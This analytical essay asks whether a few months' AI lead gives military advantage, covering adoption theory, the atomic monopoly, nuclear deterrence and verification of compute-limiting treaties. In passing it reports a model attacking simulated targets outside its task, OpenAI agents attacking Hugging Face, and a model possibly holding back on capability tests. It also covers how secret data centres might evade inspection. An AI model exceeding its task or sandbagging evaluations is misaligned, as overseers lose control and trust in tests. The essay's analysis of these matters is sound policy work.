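The tests that put China four to seven months behind measure how well models write code, solve problems or break into software. To use a model in war, an armed force also has to run it on computers cleared for secret data, connect it to sensors, radios and weapons, and test it against enemy jamming and deception. If the model will fly drones, those have to be built too. Commanders have to decide what the model may do without human approval, which is part of doctrine (the agreed way of fighting), and soldiers have to practise using the model.

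The Cipher Brief, an American website on national security, calls a lead of a few months "effectively meaningless" in military terms, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. That doesn't quite follow. If both sides take three years, the one that had the model seven months earlier also fields it seven months earlier. Slow adoption cancels the leader's advantage only if the leader is the slower of the two. Measured as calendar lags,

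lead in the field = lead in models + (follower's adoption time − leader's adoption time)

Suppose the leader is seven months ahead in models but takes 36 months to adopt one, while the follower takes 24. The follower saves 12 months in adoption, so it has the weapon five months before the leader. A modest difference in adoption time can outweigh a lead this short.

In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre treat getting national security organisations to use AI as a separate race from inventing it. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, made the same point to Pruet and colleagues when he compared an armed force that can't absorb AI to someone at a feast with his jaw wired shut.

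### Electricity and the slow adoption of general technologies

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that adoption decides which countries become powerful. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024) summarises the argument of his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*: countries rise more by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, through many parts of their economies than by dominating a few new industries. Ding calls this spread "diffusion", by which he means adoption within a country, not copying between countries. He bases the argument on the histories of Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan, according to Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025).

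Ding uses the Soviet Union to warn against measuring technological strength by counting inventions. In Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), he quotes a 1969 CIA assessment that found no major Soviet industry where the technology in use was, on average, as good as in the United States or Western Europe. He thinks China now has a similar weakness, which people miss when they count patents, papers and research spending. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he criticises American security officials for preparing for a sprint to artificial general intelligence rather than a marathon of adoption.

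It is unclear whether the United States would win a long race to adopt AI. The Stanford AI Index for 2026 ranks it 24th for AI adoption, at 28%, compared with 61% for Singapore. Sytsma also considers China good at deploying AI, which is hard to reconcile with Ding's view.

Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, apply the theory to war by studying how armed forces adopted electricity. Electricity gave armies and navies searchlights, telephones, radio and better ways of aiming guns, along with factories that could mass-produce weapons, but not the electric rays of destruction that writers in the 1890s had expected. Adoption took decades. The first warship with electric lighting dates from 1881, according to the paper's supplementary appendix, but by the First World War only a third of Britain's dreadnoughts, its most modern battleships, had electric control of all their guns. The US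 Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to do so fully, because senior officers thought it would weaken their authority aboard ship.

Russia's armed forces struggled to use electricity because they had no strong electrical industry behind them. The military paid for research, trained scientists and built good electric mines, but the country had few electricians and imported its key components. At Tannenberg in 1914, Russian units lacked telephones and the skill to encrypt their messages. The Germans learned the Russians' marching orders and took 100,000 prisoners. To check whether Russia was behind in everything, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which need only a small group of specialists. Russia came much closer to matching Britain in submarines than in the military use of electricity.

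"Engines of Power", a paper by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, concludes that AI will favour armed forces that can draw on a large civilian workforce of AI engineers more than those with a few star researchers or the best model. If AI takes as long as electricity did to change warfare, counting from the deep learning advances of the early 2010s, its main military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s.

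Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that this is a single case. The timetable could be much shorter for AI than for electricity, because an AI agent can write the software that connects it to an old military database, while a dynamo couldn't rewire a factory. An agent can do less about an admiral who doesn't want it, or about trials that need real troops and real weather. Delays of that kind made up most of the Navy's 15 years with radio.

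### Why the leader may be slow to use its lead

Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory predicts which armed forces will adopt an innovation and how fast it will spread, based on how much money it takes and how far an armed force has to reorganise to use it (Horowitz, 2018, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*). Innovations that require little of either spread quickly, so being first gains little. The first adopter's advantage lasts longer when an innovation is expensive and disruptive, but the first adopter may not be the country that was ahead before.

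The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. It was the best in the world at using battleships, so it saw the carrier's aircraft mainly as spotters for battleship guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a floating airfield, which changed naval war. Similarly, every country in Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph in the mid-nineteenth century, but Prussia was the first to work out how to combine them to move and direct an army quickly.

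How much AI disrupts a military depends on how it is used. Project Maven, an American programme that uses AI to analyse drone footage, threatened nobody's position. Swarms of cheap autonomous aircraft would threaten the standing of fighter pilots, who dominate the US Air Force. As an example of resistance to such disruption, Horowitz cites the American military's failure to fund the X-47B, a drone that could land itself on a carrier.

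It is harder to judge how much cost limits the spread of AI. Horowitz pointed out that training a model takes expensive hardware but running it takes much less, so a finished model can spread like any other software. This is less true now that models do better when given more computing power for each problem.

Horowitz and Ding disagree about who gains from a technology that civilians develop. Horowitz thinks it could spread quickly to armed forces everywhere and narrow the gap between them. Ding and Dafoe reply that buying the technology is not enough, just as an army could not electrify itself merely by buying a dynamo. Both could be right about different uses. A translation program may reach every army within months, while a system that coordinates aircraft, ships and satellites would need many engineers and years of exercises. But Horowitz expects longer first-mover advantages if the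 best military systems depend on secret research, or on more computing than most countries can afford.

### What armed forces did with AI in 2026

In January 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed an AI Acceleration Strategy based on the principle that moving too slowly had become riskier than moving imperfectly. The Cipher Brief reports that the budget did not reflect this priority. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the site that most programmes get stuck between a working prototype and a system that commanders trust. Before officials can approve AI for battle, they need clean data, secure computers, clear rules about who may authorise what, and records they can audit. Congress has told the Pentagon to create a department-wide framework for assessing and buying AI, which suggests that it lacked one. Nobody has published how many months approval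 adds, so the claim that it takes years rests mostly on the judgment of people like Estes.

Dependence on network connections is another obstacle. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon gives access to its models only through the cloud, so engineers can't build them into weapons or sensors. An enemy would also try to cut the link early in a war. In March the US Army announced Project ARIA, partly to develop AI that works when communications fail, but the work is at an early stage. American forces already use AI for intelligence and planning, where connections are more reliable.

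The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows that an army can lose access to one of the best models through a contract dispute with the company that owns it, even while its country leads on every benchmark. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified American networks, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth $200 million. Talks later broke down because Anthropic would not waive its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had never before applied to an American company, and Anthropic sued. The government has other suppliers, though, and in a war both sides might give way.

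The Cipher Brief argues that China can put its technology companies to work for its armed forces much faster than the United States can. Its examples are less impressive than this claim, and one of them is DeepSeek's role in modernising military healthcare. China also publishes less about its failures, and comparing American difficulties with Chinese plans favours China.

The clearest evidence of fast adoption comes from the war in Ukraine. Arbel and Tokson report that both Ukraine and Russia use drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission. Neither country develops frontier models. Urgent need and constant practice against a real enemy seem to have sped up adoption more than a lead in AI would have.

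### Why complex weapons are hard to copy

Once a country has built an advanced weapon, its rivals may take a long time to match it. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) argues that weapons have become so complex that copying no longer saves much time or money. Before the First World War, Germany built battleships comparable to Britain's Dreadnought. China has had far more trouble matching American stealth fighters, despite having access to foreign trade, investment and stolen designs that imperial Germany lacked.

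The interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019) explains that much of the knowledge needed to build advanced military technology is tacit, learned through experience and never written down. It is also spread over thousands of workers, so hiring or kidnapping one engineer gains little. A slight impurity in a turbine blade or a cooling hole of the wrong width can destroy an engine, and a flawless part may corrode when placed next to another. China had worked on one type of jet engine since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion in a decade, but in 2019 its best engines were still exploding in ground tests.

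If the leader in AI used its models to develop better aircraft or submarines, that advantage could last for many years after the follower had caught up in AI, because the follower would still have to learn how to build them. But the leader would have to learn this first. Even if a model could design a better engine in a week, workers would still have to learn how to cast the blades.

Complexity also stops protecting a leader if simpler weapons start to decide wars. In the same interview, Mauro Gilli said that earlier fears of imminent drone wars now looked "surreal", because drones were vulnerable to simple countermeasures and needed communications that most countries lacked. The war in Ukraine has since proved him wrong about the importance of drones. Pruet and colleagues note that unmanned systems there have undermined old assumptions about whether large weapons can survive.

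### The American nuclear monopoly

From July 1945 until August 1949, the United States was the only country able to make atomic bombs, and it used two of them in that time. No company has such a lead in AI today. The bomb's military value was also far easier to recognise than that of a better language model. Even so, the United States took years to turn the technology into a force that could fight a major war. In mid-1946 it had about nine bombs. Two years later it had about 50, none of them assembled, and only about 30 aircraft that could carry them.

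In May 1949, three months before the United States lost its monopoly on atomic weapons, an American military committee assessed the plan for an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It concluded that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

The nuclear monopoly did bring some benefits. It let the United States send most of its soldiers home while the Soviet Union kept a large army in Europe, and it reassured the governments that joined NATO in 1949. It may have deterred a Soviet attack, but nobody knows whether Stalin wanted one.

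The American monopoly on atomic bombs didn't stop the Soviet Union from imposing communist governments across Eastern Europe. Nor did it stop Stalin from blocking the roads and railways to West Berlin in June 1948. President Truman sent bombers to Britain as a signal, though they weren't equipped to carry atomic bombs, and an airlift of food and coal kept the city going.

The lead also ended sooner than most American officials expected. In the summer of 1949, the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. The bombing of Hiroshima had shown that a bomb was possible, and spies had supplied the design of the one dropped on Nagasaki, which Soviet engineers copied closely.

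#### The Baruch Plan

During its monopoly, the United States offered to give up its bombs under a plan that Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines, and would inspect all countries. Violators would face punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

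The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then work out controls. He also insisted on keeping the veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan got no further because it couldn't work without Soviet consent.

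The two sides disagreed over the order of the steps because the United States was ahead. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and given up its own project while the United States still had bombs. Even after the United States scrapped them, its scientists would have known how to make more. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have given up its advantage before it could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Stalin's project was well under way, so he had good reason to expect that waiting would improve his position. Historians still disagree about whether either government would have accepted any workable plan.

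#### How far the comparison carries

The American atomic monopoly is good evidence that being years ahead in a decisive technology doesn't automatically let a country dictate to a rival. An AI leader facing China would have less freedom than Truman had in one respect, because China can already retaliate with nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union couldn't do before 1949.

In other respects, the comparison with the bomb could understate the strength of an AI lead. American factories produced bombs slowly, but a company can run thousands of copies of a finished model as soon as it has enough chips. Unlike the bomb, AI already helps to develop its successors. The first Soviet bomb ended the American monopoly at once, because even a few bombs can destroy cities. But a follower that reaches the leader's old level in AI may still be far behind in abilities with no upper limit, such as finding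 flaws in software.

### Where a few months could be enough

Cyber operations need fewer of the steps that slow down other military uses of AI. Nobody has to build an aircraft or train a pilot, and the same flaw may exist in thousands of computers. Pruet and colleagues use cyber security as their example of "spiky AI", meaning AI that is extraordinarily capable in a narrow area and can therefore give its holder a sudden advantage there.

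Two models of 2026 came close to this description. The first was Claude Mythos Preview in April. When the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out three months later, it was still far behind the best American models in cyberattacks. The second was GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* in September that this was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, and it reserved the model's full abilities for a small group of testers. For some months, American companies had cyber capabilities that their Chinese rivals apparently lacked.

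A short advantage of this kind could have lasting effects. A government with such a model could look for flaws in a rival's power grid or military networks and leave hidden ways back in, which might still work after the rival had an equally good model. It could also repair its own software before the rival learned to attack it.

This may not be enough to decide a war. Defenders find intruders and replace software, so an attacker can't be sure that access gained in April will work in October. The most important military systems are often cut off from public networks. Evaluators test models on known flaws and simulated companies, so the results can't show how the models would perform against an alert military opponent. No public evidence shows that either model gave the United States a lasting military advantage.

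The holder of a capability may not fully control it either, as OpenAI found when its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to The Next Web, the British institute found that Astra, without its cyber safeguards, attacked simulated targets outside its task more often than an earlier OpenAI model did. A general would hesitate to rely on a weapon that might attack without orders.

Pruet and colleagues suggest that military planning could also have sharp thresholds, where a small difference in ability has a large effect. Some moves look attractive at first and turn out badly only many steps later, as when an army shifts its supplies to a route that the enemy can cut. If one side's AI reliably plans ten steps ahead and the other's only eight, the first side can set traps that take effect on the ninth step, and the second won't foresee them. This argument is still theoretical, and real wars involve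 more chance and missing information than the games in which AI has shown such foresight.

### Whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence

A lead in AI couldn't give one nuclear power a decisive strategic advantage over another unless it removed the other's ability to retaliate. *Against racing to AGI* describes how AI might do this. Autonomous weapons could strike command centres and missiles very quickly, and AI could analyse intelligence well enough to locate mobile missiles and submarines.

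Submarines are the hardest to find, and the United States, Britain, France and Russia all rely on them heavily. Pruet and colleagues imagine that from 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at today's rate, while navies would still be putting into service submarines designed on the assumption that progress would continue at the old rate. At that speed, a country six months ahead would have a lead equal to five years of research at today's rate. Researchers have begun using AI to look for superconductors, which could make detectors more sensitive, but there has been no confirmed breakthrough. Even after a breakthrough, the leader would have to build the detectors and spread them through the oceans, which is slow and hard to hide.

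An attacker would also have to destroy almost everything it found. Suppose a country has 100 nuclear weapons in separate places, and the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number that survive | Chance that none survive |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Even a 99% chance of disabling each weapon would leave the attacker more likely than not to face retaliation. An attack that disabled the whole command system at once would avoid this problem, because the weapons would no longer fail independently. But Arbel and Tokson point out that many Chinese, Russian and American nuclear systems aren't networked, which makes them hard to disable this way. The attacker also couldn't rehearse against the real system, so it would have to trust a success rate it had never observed.

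Deterrence could weaken before anyone was able to find a rival's weapons. *Against racing to AGI* notes that the impression that a rival has this ability may be enough. A government that feared losing its weapons might put them on higher alert or let commanders launch sooner, which would make a false alarm more dangerous.

No one knows how large a lead a country would need for dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum divide AI progress into numbered levels of capability and doubt that a lead of one level would ever be enough. The leader might need to be at level 30 while the rival was at level 15. The United States and China are probably much closer than that, and only a very large acceleration in the leader's research, or a long interruption in the follower's, would create such a wide gap.

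## What inspectors could check and what they could not

Arms control agreements usually limit things that inspectors can count. START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, allowed each side 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Missile silos are large and don't move, so each country could watch the other's by satellite. The two sides also carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years. Nobody can count an AI model's capabilities this way. Even its developer often learns what it can do only by testing it after training.

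Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict them before training, so MIRI's draft agreement limits compute instead. Most other detailed proposals also rely on controlling hardware. Compute is a practical substitute because a frontier model needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few companies can make. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, so inspectors would have few factories to watch.

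*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) draws a comparison with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which controls the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons. It also discusses comparing cloud companies to banks, which governments use to monitor financial transactions. That comparison doesn't work for a laboratory or an army with its own chips, because no outside company handles its computing.

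### The limits in MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the developer would have to show its code and data to the agreement's technical body. Smaller runs would need no approval. For existing models, the draft bans further training above 10²³ operations.

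The draft would also require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (which cost around $500,000 in 2025) to be in a declared and monitored facility. Countries would have 120 days to find and declare these groups. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because that many H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

They describe these numbers as guesses. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, some of which set the ceiling a thousand times higher. The ceiling determines how small a secret data centre inspectors would have to find. The table uses MIRI's assumption that chips run at half their top speed, and assumes that training speeds up in proportion to the number of chips.

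| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 4 months |

A secret data centre with 10,000 H100s could break MIRI's limit in little more than a day, but would need over three years to break the higher one. The higher limit is much easier to enforce, but it also allows far more capable models.

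### Finding the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, examines how inspectors could locate compute, check what it is being used for and confirm the results of tests on models.

To help inspectors locate compute, each country could list its data centres and the chips in them. Inspectors would visit, check the identity of a random sample of chips, and install cameras to make sure nobody removed chips between visits. None of this needs new technology, so it could begin as soon as governments granted access. New chips are easier to track than old ones because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips.

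A chip could also help prove its location. Servers in known places would send it a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. A secret key inside the chip would show that the reply came from that chip. The key is the weak point, because anyone who extracted it could make another device answer instead.

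In late 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought secure on-chip mechanisms were at least two years away. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and expected them to take another two to five years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using export controls to test verification methods before a treaty needs them. It classifies timing-based checks of a chip's location as novel but not invasive, and audits of how much computing cloud companies provide to customers as relatively invasive.

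Neither inspections nor timing can find undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the data centres for only 15% of the total. Many of the other 4.5 million chips probably have traceable owners too, which leaves roughly a million unaccounted for.

Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. Below that size, a data centre looks increasingly like any other commercial building. This estimate relies on a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten think others couldn't rule out that a government had hidden a data centre with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

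MIRI's draft requires countries to declare chip clusters about 600 times smaller than the ones satellites reliably find. To find clusters that small, inspectors would need sales records, interviews and help from the local police, so they would depend partly on the government they were checking. Hidden chips become less of a problem over time if inspectors can track all new ones, because AI chips are typically replaced after a few years and a secret project couldn't easily get more.

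### Checking what the chips are doing

Training a model and running one both consist of huge amounts of simple arithmetic, so it isn't obvious from a chip's activity which it is doing. Inspectors could tell operators to switch the chips off, but this would also end useful services. Reading all the code would expose the models, which may be among a government's most closely guarded secrets. Scher and Thiergart therefore look for methods that reveal less.

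One way to check a training run is to repeat small parts of it. During training, the operator would regularly save the model's weights and record the data and settings it used. An inspector would rerun a randomly chosen stretch from the saved weights and see whether the result matched. If 5% of the stretches were false, checking 60 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one, even in a record with many thousands. The inspector would need a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak the model. Scher and Thiergart estimated that the method would take one to five years to develop.

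Another method is to limit the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together must exchange large amounts of data, while chips that run a model to answer questions need to send out little more than text. Inspectors could require operators to divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Each group could run existing models, but the groups couldn't efficiently train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart thought this could be ready within a year, using existing equipment and without anyone seeing the code. But the limits could also block permitted services that handle images or video, and they would stop working if developers learned to train well over slow connections.

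A third possibility is to seal each chip in a box with a small secure processor, which would monitor the chip or control which other chips it could communicate with. Tampering with the box would destroy the chip. The system would take two to five years to develop, and each government would need to be sure that the other hadn't built in a secret way around it.

Inspectors could combine these methods in what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. They would add up the work they had verified, compare it with the most the chips could have done, and check that the remainder was too small for a forbidden run. This is difficult when the limit is low. In 30 days, 100,000 H100s running at half speed perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations. If inspectors accounted for 99% of this work, the remaining 1% would still be more than twice MIRI's limit. The totals don't match exactly even when the records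 are honest, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory.

### Certifying tests of a model

Some agreements might let countries keep developing AI as long as their models passed certain tests. An inspector would then have to confirm that the model a company used was the one it had tested. Software can calculate a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's weights that changes if the weights change. If the hash is the same during the test and in use, the model is the same.

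A protected area of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, could calculate and sign the fingerprint. It could also run the test without showing the weights to the inspector or the questions to the developer. Scher and Thiergart estimated that making this work would take one to four years. At the time, Nvidia's version worked with only one chip at a time and wasn't designed to resist advanced physical attacks.

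A test can show that a model has an ability but can't show that it lacks one, and better hardware wouldn't solve this problem. Evaluators may miss a way of getting better results, the developer may deliberately make the model do badly, or the model itself may hold back. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to prove that testers have found everything a sufficiently advanced model can do. A certified test result would therefore be weaker evidence than a count of chips, even though it measures something closer to what governments fear.

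### Six ways to detect a violation

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification, three using technology and three relying on people.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their own work | A supplier could build in a way around them |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
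| Sensors | Power meters and other instruments show how hard the chips are working | Checking the readings against declared work probably needs separate, trusted chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can safely report violations | They depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Staff may lie without being caught |
| National intelligence | Each country spies on the other's programme | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

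The layers can compensate for each other's weaknesses. If a supplier had secretly weakened a chip's security features, a network tap from a different source could still record the chip's traffic. If the tap missed something, the power meters might show that the chips had done more work than the operator declared. A secret data centre would have no taps or meters, but someone who works there might report it.

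Suppose each of the six layers has an independent 30% chance of detecting a violation. Together they would detect it 88% of the time. If only the three layers that rely on people were available for a secret data centre, the chance would fall to 66%. It could be as low as 30% if those three also tended to fail together because only a small and loyal group knew about the project. The number of layers therefore matters less than whether the same plan could defeat several of them.

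The layers that rely on people could start with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect a determined state to be able to get around the technical layers until researchers improve them substantially. They designed the system to detect the use of thousands of chips for several months. It might miss a 28-hour run, so it suits a high ceiling better than MIRI's lower one.

#### Trials in 2026

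Engineers have begun to try some of these methods on working machines. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot system the company is building to repeat parts of a workload on a rack of Nvidia H200s, with network taps to record the traffic. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a larger trial on a cluster that does real work for a government-funded research institute. The institute attacks the verification system using a plan Lucid doesn't see in advance. Before testing began, Lucid and the institute agreed on rules for publishing the results, which Amodo says cover negative findings.

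These are the companies' own descriptions of unfinished work, so they show that people are testing the methods but not that the methods work. A rack in a cooperative laboratory is also much easier to check than a data centre run by a hostile government. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a way to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster without a processor that both sides have to trust, but it does not address undeclared chips.

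### Why a fixed limit loosens

A limit on compute limits capability only while algorithmic efficiency stays the same. The table shows how the compute needed to match a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would fall at two of the rates researchers have estimated, and how long the training would take on 16 H100s, the largest group MIRI would leave unmonitored.

| Years after the limit starts | Compute needed at 3x a year | Time on 16 H100s | Compute needed at 6x a year | Time on 16 H100s |
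|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months | 1.7 × 10²³ | 4 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days | 2.8 × 10²² | 20 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 3.4 days |

After three years, the same capability needs 1/27 of the compute at the slower rate and 1/216 at the faster one. At the faster rate, a developer could by then train such a model without telling anyone, because the run would use fewer than the 10²² operations that require approval. At the slower rate, this would take a little over four years. The ban would also weaken. It would initially forbid training a model like DeepSeek's V3, but after one year at the slower rate, an equally good model would need only 10²⁴ operations.

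Governments could lower the limits every year, but to offset three years of 3x annual progress, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall below a single chip. Koopmanschap and Barten find that as limits fell, the search for hidden chips would be the first check to fail. Inspectors could still monitor the chips they knew about and track new ones from the factory, but more and more of the violations would be small enough to hide.

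#### Restricting research

The research ban in MIRI's draft is meant to stop this erosion. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could check compliance because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Inspectors could interview these people, protect whistleblowers, and make sure approved training runs used only techniques from an agreed list.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that researchers need compute to test their ideas and that few experts can now advance the frontier. Both facts make secret research easier to detect. The paper also predicts that AI will automate much of the research, so fewer people would need to know about a secret project and interviews would reveal less. A single discovery could also suddenly loosen the compute limit. By one estimate, the transformer reduced the compute needed for training by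 a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress if training efficiency improves 3x a year.

#### Training across several sites

Treating a small group of chips as harmless assumes that small groups can't work together. Developers are getting better at distributed training, in which chips in different places train one model. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the main difficulties for verification, because data centres that are harmless on their own could be dangerous when combined. They therefore recommend tracking chips rather than looking for large buildings. Better distributed training would also mean that inspectors had many more sites to monitor and that limits on connection speeds gave less protection.

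#### Gains from running a model for longer

Daley points out that letting a model reason for longer can add capabilities with no training run for inspectors to detect. He therefore considers training compute a useful warning sign for now, but not a permanent measure of capability.

An agreement could limit how many chips run models, or require monitoring of what they run. MIRI's draft leaves existing models in use, so the gains from running them would continue during the halt and favour the country with more chips. The capability gap would therefore still change somewhat during a freeze on training.

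### Weights that are already public

Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many such models, so the draft only limits how much people can modify them and doesn't try to stop people from using them. Sixteen H100s would take 73 days to reach the draft's limit of 10²³ operations for further training.

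Each copy of a model is a file, so inspectors can't count copies as they count chips. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in one byte. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so a group of chips small enough to need no monitoring could hold and run the model.

Published weights give every country a minimum capability that it could keep regardless of any agreement. That minimum is now quite high, since recent estimates put open models four to six months behind closed ones. If members agreed to stop all training tomorrow, countries outside the agreement could start from a nearly current model. Members could refuse to sell those countries chips, but this would only limit how many copies of the model they could run and how quickly they could improve it.

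Each new open-weights model released before an agreement raises this minimum. A first step could be an agreement to stop publishing the weights of frontier models, which would be easy to check because any release would be public. But Chinese companies would have to change much more than the leading American ones, which already keep their best models closed.

### Checking weapons instead of models

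If an agreement limited only the uses of AI, inspectors could check whether AI in a military drone or similar machine is able to control certain functions, such as the use of force. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed ways to do this. Inspectors would examine only the software for those functions, or look for AI chips and see which parts of the machine they control. The owner could keep the rest of the design secret.

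The main weakness is that the owner could install different software after the inspectors left. CSET suggests recording a hash of the approved software, so that a later inspection would reveal any change, and using a sensor to monitor the radiation that electronics give off when they run code. These ideas need more research to show whether they would work in practice. Inspectors also couldn't use them to learn who had the better models, so the ideas could support a ban on certain weapons but not a limit on the size of a lead.

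### What inspections give away

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered to allow three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Earthquake sensors couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the site, and they might also spy. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

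Daley uses this example to introduce an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman about why arms control is rare. A country needs to see enough of its rival's activities to know that the rival is complying, but what it sees may also help it in a later war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access would reveal cheating without endangering the country that grants it. That level is hardest to find when permitted and forbidden work happen in the same building. Unlike a missile silo, which has one purpose, a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

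A data centre has something in common with both. It is large and uses a lot of electricity, but the same chips may serve customers, researchers and spies. To check whether a training run stayed below the limit, inspectors might ask how many chips there were, how they were connected and how busy they were. They could also learn from the answers how quickly the country could expand its AI programme in a crisis, and which sites supported its armed forces.

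#### How solving one problem can worsen another

Daley argues that fixing one problem with AI verification can make another worse. Suppose a government fears spying and gives inspectors less data. The inspectors are less certain that it is complying, so they use better AI to analyse what they have. But the same AI can extract more secrets from the data, including data from years ago. The government then restricts access further, while the other side asks for more access to make up for it.

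Politicians can make this worse, because no measurement can determine how much uncertainty a country should accept. Opponents of a nuclear test ban pointed to ways of muffling an underground explosion and said that any remaining chance of cheating was too much. Supporters replied that muffling was difficult and that getting caught would have serious consequences. Opponents of an AI agreement could similarly treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that verification is impossible. Daley wants independent experts to test such claims in advance and publish how uncertain their results are, though he doesn't expect this to remove the politics.

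His argument describes a danger, not something that has already happened with AI. How serious the danger is depends on how well inspectors can separate the fact they need from the secrets around it. Daley calls this "filterability" and says it is still a conjecture that monitoring of frontier compute could achieve it when the opponent is a state.

#### Privacy-preserving checks

Older treaties achieved some of this separation with simple rules. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, inspectors watched the gates of former missile factories for 13 years. They could weigh large vehicles that left and x-ray some of them, but they couldn't go inside. This worked because a missile is too big to carry out unnoticed. An inspector at the gate of a data centre would learn much less, since a model's weights can leave over a cable.

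MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a technical form of inspection. Network taps would record a cluster's traffic, and the operator would commit to the records so that it couldn't change them later. The system would then check a random sample on computers with no connection to the outside world. Inspectors would learn whether the sample matched the operator's declaration, but wouldn't take away the model or its data. Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the isolated computers. They prove mathematically that a statement is true, for example that a run used fewer than 10²⁴ operations, without revealing anything else.

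Such proofs address part of Daley's concern by limiting what a country learns from the proof itself. That country could still learn more by combining the timing of many proofs with satellite images, power use and job advertisements. Daley notes that recent work has measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, a much smaller problem than protecting a whole system from attack by a government. Some leakage seems unavoidable, so governments would have to decide whether the added confidence was worth what they revealed.

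#### Starting with an incomplete system

In 2023, Mauricio Baker, who co-wrote the six-layer proposal, concluded from nuclear arms control that governments needn't wait until every method is ready. He recommended building an incomplete system first, with the legal powers and precedents that would let governments close its gaps quickly once they had the political will.

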